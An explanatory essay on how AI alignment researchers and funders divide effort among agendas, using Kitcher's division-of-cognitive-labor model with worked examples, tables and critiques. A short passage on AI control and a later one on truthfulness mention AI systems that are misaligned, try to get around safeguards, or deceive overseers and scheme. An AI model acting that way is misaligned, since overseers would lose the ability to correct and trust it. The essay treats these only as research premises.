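# Individual research bets and the spread of effort across AI alignment research

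## Research bets in AI alignment and who places them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, the journalist Singh defines an aligned system as one that acts on human intentions, values and goals instead of just following instructions to the letter. Researchers worry most about future systems that are more capable than their supervisors, because people may be unable to tell whether such a system's reasoning is sound or whether its behaviour has drifted from what they wanted.

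AI alignment has no agreed method. A limited number of people pursue several lines of work, which rest on different guesses about what the problem is. Each researcher or organization usually backs the approach it thinks best, but the field as a whole may do better if people spread their effort over several approaches. Alignment researchers have debated how far those two aims conflict, and what anyone can do about it, since at least 2017.

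### Why nobody knows which approach will work

The systems that matter most do not exist yet, so researchers test their methods on weaker ones and hope that the results carry over. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, illustrates why they may not with a chess comparison in which a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's. Anthropic sketched three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic declined to choose among them. It also pointed out that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very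 powerful systems arrive, so the evidence needed to rank the approaches may come late.

Experts with access to much the same evidence disagree widely about how large the alignment problem is. In Transformer's March 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso said he had quit his safety job because he expects current strategies to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. In September 2026, as Singh reported, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally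 sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build as fast and as easily as they can. These figures are not strictly comparable, because extinction and takeover are different events and the estimates assume different conditions. Still, people who disagree this much about the problem are unlikely to agree on what to work on.

### Five agendas and what each takes for granted

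A research agenda is a line of work with its own assumptions about what makes alignment hard and how to solve it. Arb Research, a consultancy, sorted a year of technical work into dozens of agendas in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Five of these agendas cover much of the range.

Training-based methods adjust a model by rewarding or correcting its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Those who rely on these methods assume that future systems will be fairly similar to current ones and that people or other AI systems will still be able to recognize a good answer.

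Scalable oversight addresses cases where that second assumption fails. Its researchers look for ways a weak supervisor can check a strong system, usually with help from other AI systems. In debate, the best-known scheme, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Debate depends on a true claim being easier to defend convincingly than a false one when both sides are skilled enough.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute, since these emerge in training rather than being written by hand. Researchers hope that a hidden goal or a lie leaves a trace inside the network that people can learn to read, even when the output looks harmless. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) see the field's main divide as between "behavioral" researchers, who study a model's inputs and outputs, and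 "representational" researchers, who study its internals. They write that the two communities have little contact.

AI control research starts from the assumption that the first very powerful AI systems are misaligned and actively trying to get around their safeguards. Researchers design monitoring and restrictions that prevent sabotage while still getting useful work out of these systems. This can only succeed if there is a period when AI systems are capable enough to be useful but not yet capable enough to defeat their safeguards.

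Agent foundations is theoretical work, mostly mathematics and philosophy, on concepts such as agency, optimization and abstraction. Its researchers want definitions precise enough to support plans for aligning systems far more capable than today's. They typically doubt that good behaviour in current models will persist after a large increase in capability.

How useful each of these agendas is depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic expects to make progress in a "medium-easy" world by repeatedly improving Constitutional AI, a training method that relies on written principles, while in a "medium-hard" world mechanistic interpretability looks like its best bet.

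### Who decides

A research bet is time or money that someone puts into an agenda whose success is uncertain. The people who place these bets control very different amounts of time and money.

A single researcher controls only their own career, as Garriga-Alonso did when he left his job, but a team lead can redirect a group. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described how his mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering for narrower work that it can test on today's models. The team also cut its research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable features. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team still calls the old goal "one bet among several", but urges other researchers who share its aims to make the same move, so a lead's decision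 can also influence people outside the team.

Company leaders also allocate computing power, which outside researchers often lack. In 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Its "chief basic research bet" was a new team meant to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher.

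Academics choose their own topics, within limits that others set. Many developers of leading models do not release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), and without them, as Reis and La Cava note, outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. A company's release policy therefore rules out some agendas for university laboratories, whatever their merits. Academic work is not limited by a lack of interest. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in its first round and announced 60 grantees.

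Mentoring programmes influence people who have not yet settled on a research agenda. MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers, so its choice of mentors affects which agendas newcomers learn firsthand.

Nonprofits can organize themselves around one idea. Researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group, founded Resolution in 2026 on the view that theory allows more of alignment research to be automated, because even a rough proof helps filter out unpromising directions. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Resolution still has to divide its money, and its job notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* asked candidates how to allocate capital "across a portfolio of research bets".

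Funders move the largest sums. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and the only initial backer of the new organization Resolution, is giving it a base of $108 million, and $52 million more if hiring and computing needs justify it (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). That grant is several times the size of the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund from government, companies and charities that is spread over 60 recipients, with UK AISI offering up to £1 million per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the fund. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it says that it does not yet know which approaches will prove most durable, and that it wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work in case its own methods stop scaling.

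### Ten people and two approaches

The field-level portfolio is how the field's people and money are divided among agendas at a given time. It is the sum of the choices above, and no one is in charge of it.

Suppose ten researchers must each pick one of two approaches. They have read the same papers, and all judge the first slightly more likely to succeed. Each picks the approach they think is best, so all ten join the first. None of them has misread the evidence, but nobody works on the second approach, which they all consider nearly as good. The tenth person on the first approach probably runs experiments that the other nine would have reached anyway.

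It would have been more useful for the tenth researcher to ask what her own work would add than to ask which approach was better. Marginal value is how much one more person or dollar raises the field's chance of success, given the effort already there. It can be low for a promising approach that many people already work on, and high for a slightly worse one that nobody works on. The tenth researcher can act on this without changing her mind about which approach is better, because pursuing an idea, or working on it, is different from believing it is true or likely to succeed. All ten can believe in the first approach while two or three of them pursue the second.

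Spreading out is not always right. If the second approach needs six people before it produces anything, a single person who switches to it wastes her time. If both approaches would fail for the same reason, working on the second does little to guard against the first failing. And if the favourite is far better, or can absorb many more people before they get in each other's way, it may be best for all ten to work on it. The right split depends on how each approach's chance of success rises as people join it, which a simple model can make precise.

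### How the question entered the field

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017), Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made an early explicit case for spreading out research effort. She argued that long-term safety work is inherently speculative because nobody knows the design, algorithms or objectives of the systems it concerns. She therefore wanted different teams to work under different assumptions, so that "at least some of us will be right".

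She then tried to map the assumptions. One was how closely future AI will resemble present AI. Researchers who expect a close resemblance run experiments on current systems, while the rest lean towards theory. Other assumptions concerned whether people should specify an ethical constraint directly or have the system learn it from human feedback, and whether a single unified agent is easier to make safe than a system of separate modules that check one another. Few researchers worked on some of the approaches, including modular designs and the less popular learning algorithms.

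Her test for a research direction was whether it helps to cover the space of reasonable assumptions. She defended the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a theoretical group whose work she called somewhat controversial, because no one else was exploring its combination of assumptions. She advised grantmakers to bring in people with different backgrounds, and mentioned the idea of a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality filter. Her test implies that someone should explore each reasonable set of assumptions, but it doesn't determine how many people should do so or how implausible an assumption has to be before it stops counting as reasonable.

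Six years later, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, approached the subject as a question of staffing in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo written as a list of discussion points. He wanted more agendas running at once, partly because powerful AI might arrive before the existing teams could work through their problems in sequence, and partly because the field should hold agendas with "decorrelated failure modes". This second aim improves on the idea of covering assumptions, because adding agendas protects the field only to the extent that a discovery that defeats one would leave the others viable.

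Kidd also argued that the field could not diversify just by deciding to, because it was short of research leads, meaning people with their own account of the threat and of how their work would reduce it. Extra engineers can speed up an existing agenda, but a new agenda needs a new lead. His evidence was anecdotal: the nonprofit Redwood Research had shrunk partly for lack of research managers, and MIRI had hired five people as soon as one suitable lead joined, despite a long hiring freeze. He recommended mentorship, which his own programme supplies, so he was not a neutral judge of it. If the constraint is real and none of the ten researchers above can lead work on the second approach, none of them can usefully leave the first. Kidd advised newcomers to "download, but don't defer", meaning that they should absorb a mentor's picture of the problem and then criticize it, so that mentoring would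 produce alternatives as well as followers.

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) dispute Krakovna's and Kidd's assumption that the field shares a goal. They distinguish three ideals called alignment. For some researchers, an aligned system reliably does what its developers and users want. Others call a system misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful social trends, such as misinformation or discrimination. A third group wants to prevent takeover by capable future systems that pursue undesirable ends and hide them.

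Progress on one goal of alignment research can set back another. Reducing a language model's tendency to state falsehoods, for example, makes the model more reliable and may limit misinformation. Someone worried about AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent, and so better able to deceive its overseers if its aims are bad. Adding a researcher to this work therefore has positive marginal value on one measure and possibly negative value on another.

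Jha and colleagues answer the objection that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. They grant that some projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several ideals at once, but say they have found no published argument for broad harmony. That is a fair point, but their own evidence of conflict is also limited. Their examples rest mostly on reasoning, and they leave it to future research to measure how often reducing falsehoods increases the abilities a scheming system would need. Their claim that the disagreement is partly factual is stronger. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority mostly do so because they find it implausible, and evidence could in principle change their minds.

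People who share a fear of AI takeover can still disagree about what counts as safety research. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that the safety community often debates whether RLHF, which also makes products more valuable, is "really" safety research, and said that it is. A researcher who disagrees would count far fewer people as working in the field.

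## How many researchers each approach should get

Most later work on this question starts from the model in the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Kitcher imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs to rule out structures, or they can guess and build toy models. All of them agree that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

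To work out what the chemists should have done, Kitcher imagined a philosopher-monarch who knows the merits of each method, can assign every scientist to one, and cares only about whether the community solves the problem. The monarch's assignment is the community-optimal distribution. The individually rational distribution arises when each scientist follows the method that looks best to them. When the two differ, scientists who all reason well do worse together than they could have.

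It doesn't help much if scientists take one another into account. Suppose a chemist looks at how many people use each method and joins the one that would be most likely to succeed with her in it. She still joins the X-ray group, even if it has so many members that she adds nothing, because she wants to be on the successful side rather than to make success more likely. One could define a rational scientist as someone who maximizes the community's chance of success, but Kitcher thought this was a form of altruism, quite different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality. He was also wary of solving the problem just by separating what a scientist believes from what she works on. Working on an idea that is probably false is a poor plan for someone who only wants true beliefs of her own, but it becomes reasonable when she has colleagues working on the alternatives.

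### The return function and the best split

The monarch has to know how a method's chance of success grows as people join it, which Kitcher called its return function. The chance is zero with nobody on the method, rises with each person, and levels off at a ceiling that no amount of extra effort can lift. The simplest curve of this kind is

p(n) = p(1 − e^(−kn))

where n is the number of people, p is the ceiling and k is the method's responsiveness to effort. Each newcomer closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so the first person adds the most and every later person adds a little less.

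Suppose that N researchers must divide between two methods and that only one of the methods can work. The field's chance of success is then the sum p1(n) + p2(N − n). This sum is largest when one more person would add the same amount to either method, because otherwise the monarch could gain by moving someone. Setting the two additions equal gives

p1·k·e^(−kn) = p2·k·e^(−k(N − n))

and solving for n gives

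n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

The second method gets researchers only if n is less than N, which requires ln p1 − ln p2 < kN. So a split is best when the field is large, the methods respond quickly to effort, or the ceilings are close together.

Suppose there are 100 researchers and two approaches with ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3 and a responsiveness of 0.05. Then kN is 5, the difference between the logarithms is about 0.51, and n is 5.51 divided by 0.1, or about 55. The field's chance of success is about 0.50 if all 100 join the better approach, and about 0.74 if 55 join it and 45 join the other. The hundredth person on the first approach adds less than 0.0002, while the first person on the second would add about 0.015, roughly 85 times as much.

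Splitting researchers between approaches matters much more than the exact split. An even split gives 0.73, a 70–30 split gives 0.72, and a 90–10 split still gives 0.61. A field can therefore get most of the benefit without knowing the ceilings precisely.

The monarch gives up nothing by spreading out, since the 55–45 split has the highest chance of success. By contrast, investors who diversify usually accept a lower expected return in exchange for a steadier one. Without diminishing returns, the monarch would have no reason to spread out.

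Scientific communities have sometimes gained because somebody backed the weaker-looking option. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move continents. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) adds the COVID-19 vaccines, the CRISPR gene-editing system and the structure of DNA, where the winning strategy was not obviously correct at the start. All of these examples eventually succeeded, so they show that an unpromising approach can win but not how often this happens.

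The wartime atomic bomb programme is better evidence because its record includes the failures. American authorities initially backed five ways of producing fissionable material. The economist F. M. Scherer reports in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) that their perceived ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the production plant eleven months later.

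### Why the size of the field matters

With only ten researchers, kN is 0.5, just under the 0.51 needed for a split, so by the same formula all ten should work on the better approach. The table shows how the answer changes as the field grows.

| Researchers in the field | Best split | Chance of success, all on the better approach | Chance of success, best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10–0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
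| 20 | 15–5 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 30–20 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 55–45 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

In a small field neither approach is crowded, so a newcomer adds most by joining the better one. Once the better approach has about ten more researchers than the other, a newcomer adds about as much to either. The field should then split newcomers evenly, which keeps the lead at about ten as the field grows. Concentrating on the better approach can therefore be right when a field is small and wrong after it has grown, even if nobody has learned anything new about either approach.

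Kitcher noted that two methods may respond to effort at different speeds. Suppose the second approach responds more slowly, with k at 0.02 instead of 0.05. It should then get nobody until the field has about 29 people. In a field of 100, however, it should get about 51, slightly more than the better approach, because returns diminish sooner on that approach.

N includes only the people who could work on either approach. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that scientists always give something up when they change methods, and concludes that a community that wants a different division of effort should plan whom it trains and hires. In alignment, probably far fewer people are free to move than work in the field, and if Kidd is right that new agendas need new leads, even fewer could start one.

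### When an approach needs a critical mass

The exponential curve makes the first person on an approach the most valuable one. That is often unrealistic, as Kitcher acknowledged, because a method may make hardly any progress until enough people work on it. His second return function is S-shaped. If M is the number of people at which a method reaches its ceiling, and s is n divided by M, then

p(n) = p(3s² − 2s³) for n below M, and p(n) = p from M onwards.

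An approach with a tenth of the people it needs has under 3% of its ceiling, and one with half of them has half.

The monarch's best split now depends on how M compares with the size of the field. With 100 researchers and ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3 as before, if each approach needs 40 people, any split that gives both at least 40 has a 0.80 chance of success. If each needs 60, the best split is about 53 to 47, which leaves both slightly short and has a chance of about 0.75. If each needs 100, everyone should join the better approach, for a chance of 0.50. An even split would leave both half-staffed and lower the chance to 0.40.

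Under the S-shaped curve, an even split of 100 people can be one of the worst choices, though it was nearly the best under the exponential curve. A neglected approach is also no longer a good place for one extra person. Where each approach needs 40 people, the first researcher to move from a crowded favourite to a neglected approach adds about 0.0006 to the field's chance of success, against 0.015 under the exponential curve. Forty who move together add 0.30 in total, which is one reason it can matter whether whole laboratories switch at once.

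Which curve fits alignment is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between agendas. Kidd's point about research leads implies something like the S-shaped curve, where reaching the threshold depends more on having a lead than on the number of researchers.

### Whether alignment researchers add up

Both curves assume that people on the same approach add to one another's work. In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI argued that alignment researchers mostly don't, or in his term, don't "stack". Researchers stack if quadrupling a highly skilled team gets the job done in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, almost every newcomer with the vision to lead research set off in a new direction instead of speeding up the leaders already at work. He had also tried and failed to get several leaders to push in a single direction. He guessed that assistants and operational support could roughly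 double one leader's pace.

Soares thought that fields often begin this way and didn't regard it as a mistake, but he worried that adding people might not save much time. In his toy model, which he called crude, every leader's approach would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path, so a hundred leaders would take as long as one. He granted that real paths differ in length and that extra people help somewhat, though perhaps not much.

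Soares's argument is compatible with spreading researchers across approaches. If an approach can use only about a leader and a few assistants, it fills up almost at once, and the monarch should open as many approaches as there are leaders. But he argues that even this may not bring a solution much sooner.

The most direct reply replaces the fixed 30 years with a random time. Suppose each path takes 30 years on average and, until it succeeds, has the same chance of success every year (an exponential distribution). Ten leaders on independent paths can then expect the first success after three years, the same as ten researchers whose work stacked perfectly on one path. But this assumes that a path can succeed in its first year. If every path needs 20 years of groundwork followed by a random wait averaging 10 years, ten leaders can expect the first success after 21 years, against 30 for a single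 leader. The dispute is therefore largely about how much of the work is groundwork that nobody can skip. Soares pointed to mathematics and physics, where workable paths sometimes became visible only to people raised on earlier attempts. His critics answered that machine learning has not needed decades of conceptual preparation.

Others replied that research agendas differ enormously in value. If a few produce nearly all of it, the best result keeps improving as the field tries more agendas. Scherer studied a similar problem in industrial research with what he called a dartboard experiment. He found that when the value of outcomes is uncertain and highly skewed, the best number of attempts rises as the cost of each attempt falls. This favours many small theoretical projects over many projects that each need a large computing budget.

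A further reply is that nobody knows how much work each approach needs to reach a solution, so the field should try many approaches first and concentrate on the promising ones later. Nelson (1959) reached a similar view in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, written at the RAND Corporation about weapons research for the US Air Force. He recommended running projects in parallel in the early, cheaper stages. He thought this most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, it is very unclear which alternative is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

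Scherer works through a numerical example that Nelson published two years later. Building a prototype aircraft takes 20 months and costs $10 million. With probability 0.4, tests reveal a good design, which takes another 20 months and $50 million to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the finished aircraft takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. With two in parallel, the averages fall to 50.8 months and $88 million, so the second prototype saves more than it costs. A third saves more time but raises the total cost.

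Prototypes are worth building because test flights reliably separate good designs from poor ones. Alignment research has no agreed equivalent, and Anthropic has warned that the evidence needed to rank alignment approaches may come late. The field can still explore different approaches, but it has less reason to concentrate researchers on a few of them afterwards.

### When little time is left

Kitcher's chemists want their answer as soon as possible, but his formula for dividing them between two methods doesn't include a deadline. He assumed that the ratio between the two methods' chances of success is the same over any period, so a shorter deadline lowers both chances by the same proportion and doesn't change the best split.

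A shorter deadline does shift the best split toward the better approach if progress depends on total person-years, though only mildly until time is very short. Halving the time then has the same effect on the split as halving the field. The responsiveness k drops from 0.05 to 0.025, and the best split among 100 researchers moves from 55–45 to 60–40. With a tenth of the time, the best split puts all 100 on the better approach.

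A deadline can also change which approach is better. An agenda that needs ten years of groundwork can contribute nothing if powerful AI arrives in five, however much it might contribute over thirty. This seems to me the most important effect of short timelines on the split of researchers, and headcounts don't capture it.

Running approaches side by side is also better than trying them in turn when time is short. In the aircraft example, Scherer considered a manager who builds one prototype, abandons it if it is poor, and tries again up to twice more. The expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. He found that the more valuable the result, the more approaches are worth running at once. However, his earlier work found that the cheapest way to reach a high chance of success by a deadline is to start few projects and add more as the deadline approaches.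 In one example with a 5% chance of success per project, the cheapest schedule over six periods was 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects. Starting slowly saves money because an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. That saving matters less in a field where researchers are already trained and the deadline is more important than the budget.

Kitcher's model of choice between rival theories shows the pull of urgency more directly. One of two theories is true, with probabilities q1 and q2, and the community can put everyone on the likelier theory or give both a fair trial. Backing the true theory from the start is worth u1, and backing the false one costs the same amount. A trial that settles the question is worth a smaller amount, u2. If p is the chance that the true theory overcomes its current problems when it has enough workers, the community should divide its labour when

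p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1

With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 0.02 times u1, so almost any chance of settling the matter justifies a split. With 0.8 and 0.2, it is 0.6 times u1. When time is short, an early start on the right theory (u1) is worth more relative to a later verdict (u2), which weakens the case for a split.

### What happens if more than one approach can work

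Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed. He said this was to simplify the algebra and that dropping the assumption leads to similar conclusions. For the two-approach example, he is right if the approaches succeed or fail independently. The field's chance of success is then p1 + p2 − p1·p2, and the best split becomes 58–42, which gives a chance of about 0.61. That is still well above the 0.50 from putting everyone on one approach, but the gain is less than half what it was under Kitcher's assumption. The field also needs about 17 people, instead of about 10, before a split is worthwhile.

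The conclusion fails if the approaches share their weaknesses. Suppose the second approach can work only in situations where the first could work too. A 55–45 split then gives about 0.49, slightly less than putting everyone on the first approach. No increase in the size of the field would justify a split, because every researcher on the first approach covers all the situations the second could cover, and some others.

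How far alignment techniques overlap in this way matters more than the difference between a 55–45 and a 70–30 split. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes, the conditions in which a technique may fail to provide safety, to see how far the techniques fail together. The paper is about defence in depth, which means using several protections at once so that one can hold if another fails. The chemists in the molecule story need only one answer, but developers can combine two partly reliable techniques with different weaknesses, which favours spreading researchers across approaches.

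Unlike the chemists, alignment researchers may also be unable to recognize a correct answer, and a method that seems to work but doesn't could lead the field to stop looking. Trying more approaches then raises the chance of a false success as well as a real one, so part of the field's effort has to go into checking results. Kitcher raised a version of this problem when he noted that ingenuity can keep a false theory looking plausible.

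### Whether anyone knows the probabilities

The best-known criticism of the model is Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg's *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011). They object to the assumption that every scientist knows each project's return function, and they doubt that such a function describes an objective feature of a project. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, never had any chance of discovering how reactions work, while scientists who held that DNA carries heredity were right all along. The true probability of success was 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. Muldoon and Weisberg conclude that any probability in between must be subjective, a bet that the community is willing to make.

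Kitcher partly anticipated this, since he defined the chance of success relative to what the community currently knows. By that definition, 0.5 and 0.3 are sensible numbers for a field that can't yet tell which approach works. The criticism does undermine the idea that everyone shares the same numbers. Alignment researchers disagree so widely about the size of the problem that they are unlikely to agree on the ceiling of any agenda.

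Muldoon and Weisberg tested how much disagreement matters by simulating 500 scientists who each choose between two projects, picking the one where they expect their own contribution to earn the most. The scientists' estimates of each project's difficulty varied around the true value. As the variation grew, the share of scientists on the wrong project rose from 1% to 7%, and it reached nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Most of these errors favoured the easier project. Errors of this size may reduce the chance of success only slightly. In the two-approach example, misplacing 12 people out of 100 lowers it from about 0.74 to 0.72.

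Errors are worse when everyone shares them. The simulated scientists were right on average, but real ones may all lean the same way. Viola cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's point that disagreement alone may lead scientists to pursue different approaches, but adds that they might instead agree on the wrong answer. Suppose the field has the two ceilings the wrong way round, so that its preferred approach has a ceiling of 0.3 and the other 0.5. If everyone works on the preferred approach, the chance of success is 0.30, while the 55–45 split still gives about 0.73. Researchers who doubt their field's ranking therefore have a stronger reason to spread their effort than the original formula implies.

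The number of available approaches is uncertain too. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes an alternative in which scientists explore a landscape of approaches and learn how valuable one is only by trying it. This is closer to Soares's picture, in which each new leader opens a direction that nobody had listed. The monarch's formula can divide people among known approaches, but it gives no guidance on how many should look for unknown ones.

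The division of labor worsened most when Muldoon and Weisberg dropped the assumption that every scientist knows what all the others are working on. They placed their 500 simulated scientists at random on a surface where distance represented difficulty of communication, and limited how far each could see. With a range of about 24 units, everyone could see everyone, and the scientists divided themselves well between the two projects. At 12 units or less, most chose the easier project, although the best division put most of them on the harder one. Below 7 units, nobody worked on the harder project. With such a short range, each scientist saw only a few colleagues on the easier project and so overestimated what joining it would add.

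## Whether researchers choosing for themselves reach a good split

No central planner divides up alignment research, so the split of effort results from many separate choices. Whether that split is good depends partly on what researchers want. Some mainly want the problem solved, by anyone. Others want the credit for solving it, and most probably want some of each. The effect of each motive is easier to see in an imaginary field where everyone has only that motive.

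### Altruists who choose one after another

Suppose the 100 researchers in the two-approach example are all altruists in Kitcher's sense, and they agree that the ceilings are 0.5 and 0.3. They enter the field one at a time. Each looks at how many people already work on each approach and joins the one where they would add more to the field's chance of success.

The first arrival would add about 0.024 on the better approach and about 0.015 on the weaker one, so she joins the better approach. The next ten people do the same. The twelfth would add 0.0141 on the better approach and 0.0146 on the weaker one, so she joins the weaker one. After that, arrivals alternate between the two approaches, and with the hundredth the split reaches 55–45, the same as the monarch's.

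The same result holds for other numbers as long as returns diminish, meaning that each additional person contributes less to an approach than the one before. The best split of 100 people yields the 100 largest contributions available across the two approaches. If each newcomer makes the largest contribution still available, the group ends up with those 100, because a larger contribution never comes after a smaller one within an approach. The argument also works for any number of approaches, and when several of them can succeed independently. Researchers don't need to know the best split in advance, or how large the field will become.

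Altruists can also repair a bad split. At 80–20, one more person on the weaker, neglected approach adds about 0.0054 to the field's chance of success, about 12 times the 0.00045 that person would add on the better one. If 25 people switch to the weaker approach one at a time, that chance rises from 0.68 to 0.74. If people can't easily switch and only newcomers respond, the repair is slower, because about 50 newcomers in a row would have to join the weaker approach to restore the balance.

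The result depends on three conditions: returns diminish from the first person on, everyone shares the same estimates, and people choose in turn and can see what earlier people chose. Alignment research probably meets none of them fully.

### When everyone responds at once

Suppose the 80 researchers on the better approach all notice the gap at the same time, perhaps because they read the same annual survey of the field. Each correctly calculates that she would be worth 12 times as much on the neglected approach if she alone moved, but they all move. Everyone is now on the weaker approach, and the chance of success has fallen from 0.68 to 0.30. The next survey shows that no one is working on the better approach, so everyone has a strong reason to move back.

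About 50 of the 80 researchers would have to move before the field was worse off than at 80–20. They could avoid moving in such numbers without anyone directing them. If each of the 80 moved with a probability of 30%, about 24 would move, and the chance of success would almost certainly be within 0.01 of the best possible. But each would need to know roughly how many others were making the same calculation.

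*Doing good together*, an article by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses the term "single-player" thinking for working out the best action while assuming that everyone else's actions stay the same. This is reasonable when other people will ignore what you do, but it goes wrong in a community whose members share aims and respond to one another. The article's main example is the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do good on the basis of evidence and which includes some AI safety researchers.

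The article recommends a "portfolio approach" instead. A person lists the opportunities that are good enough for the community to want someone working on them, estimates the ideal allocation of people among them, and then asks what she can do to move the community closer to it. 80,000 Hours gives rough figures for how a community might divide its people among whole problem areas even if everyone agreed on the priorities. About 40% would work in the most effective area, 23% in the next one or two, and 15% across neglected areas that might later turn out to be the most important. The rest would research priorities or work in areas where success is likely. These figures are judgement calls, and according to the article each could easily shift by ten points or more.

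The portfolio approach also changes how a researcher should count her own contribution. Suppose Amy can take on a neglected project worth 10 units, and there is an 80% chance that Bob would do it if she didn't. In a single-player calculation, she subtracts what would have happened anyway and gets 2 units. But taking the project also frees Bob to do something else. If his next-best project is worth 6 units, she should add 80% of that, for a total of 6.8. The chance that someone else will take on a neglected project is therefore a weaker reason to avoid it than the single-player calculation implies, provided that the other person has similar aims and another useful project to do.

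### When researchers disagree about the numbers

Altruists with different estimates can settle on a poor split and see no reason to leave it. In the two-approach example, someone who believes the true ceilings wants the better approach to have about ten more people than the weaker one, while someone who thinks it is 20 times as promising wants it to have 60 more. Suppose 80 researchers hold that exaggerated view and the other 20 think the two approaches are equally promising. With 80 people on the better approach and 20 on the weaker one, every researcher believes she is already where she adds most, so nobody moves. The field loses about 0.06 of its chance of success as a result.

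Good intentions don't help here, because each researcher is maximizing the field's chance of success as she sees it. A trade might help. 80,000 Hours imagines someone choosing between two options. She values the first at 10 units and the second at 11, while others in her community value them at 30 and 10. It argues that she should usually take the first, because she loses one unit by her own estimate, the others gain 20 by theirs, and she can expect them to return the favour. She should also consider that the others may be right. Between research agendas, such a trade would require a researcher to spend years on work she considers second best and trust others to do the same for her, which is a lot to ask when they have no agreement.

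### When one person can't make a difference

If approaches need a critical mass, even altruists with perfect information can see little value in joining a neglected one. On the S-shaped curve, when each approach needs 40 people and all 100 researchers are on the better one, the first person to switch adds almost nothing.

In principle, the lone altruist should still go, because the better approach has 60 more people than it can use and loses nothing when she leaves. But the gain is only 0.0006, and almost any effort spent retraining, or other useful work she could do where she is, would outweigh it. If each researcher considers only what she would add by herself, the field can ignore an approach that should have 40 people.

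A researcher choosing for herself needs to know what a group would add and whether the group will form. 80,000 Hours points out that some better arrangements are possible only if everyone switches at once, which takes common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the others will switch too. She can't get that by calculating privately, so somebody has to announce the move, recruit for it or fund it.

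### Fit and comparative advantage

The discussion so far has treated researchers as interchangeable, but they have spent years learning particular skills. A mathematician who would be excellent at agent foundations may be a poor experimentalist.

80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* distinguishes personal fit from comparative advantage, which people often confuse. Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job compared with others who are likely to take it. Someone's comparative advantage is the job in which they do the most good, taking into account what the others could do instead. In the article's example, Carlie would produce 2 units in research and 7 in outreach, and Dave would produce 1 and 4. If there is plenty of room in outreach, both should work there, for a total of 11. If there is room for only one person in each job,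 Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8, compared with 6 if they swapped.

Dave ends up in research even though Carlie is better at it, because she would give up 5 units by leaving outreach and he gives up only 3. But this holds only if the two respond to each other. If Dave insists on doing outreach regardless of what Carlie does, she would add nothing there and should do research.

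In the two-approach example, a researcher has to weigh her fit with each approach against how neglected it is. The table shows how productive a newcomer must be on the weaker approach, as a share of her productivity on the better one, to contribute more by working on the weaker one.

| Current split | Value of one more person on the weaker approach, relative to the better one | Productivity at which she adds the same on either |
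|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 33 times | 3% |
| 80–20 | 12 times | 8% |
| 70–30 | 4.4 times | 23% |
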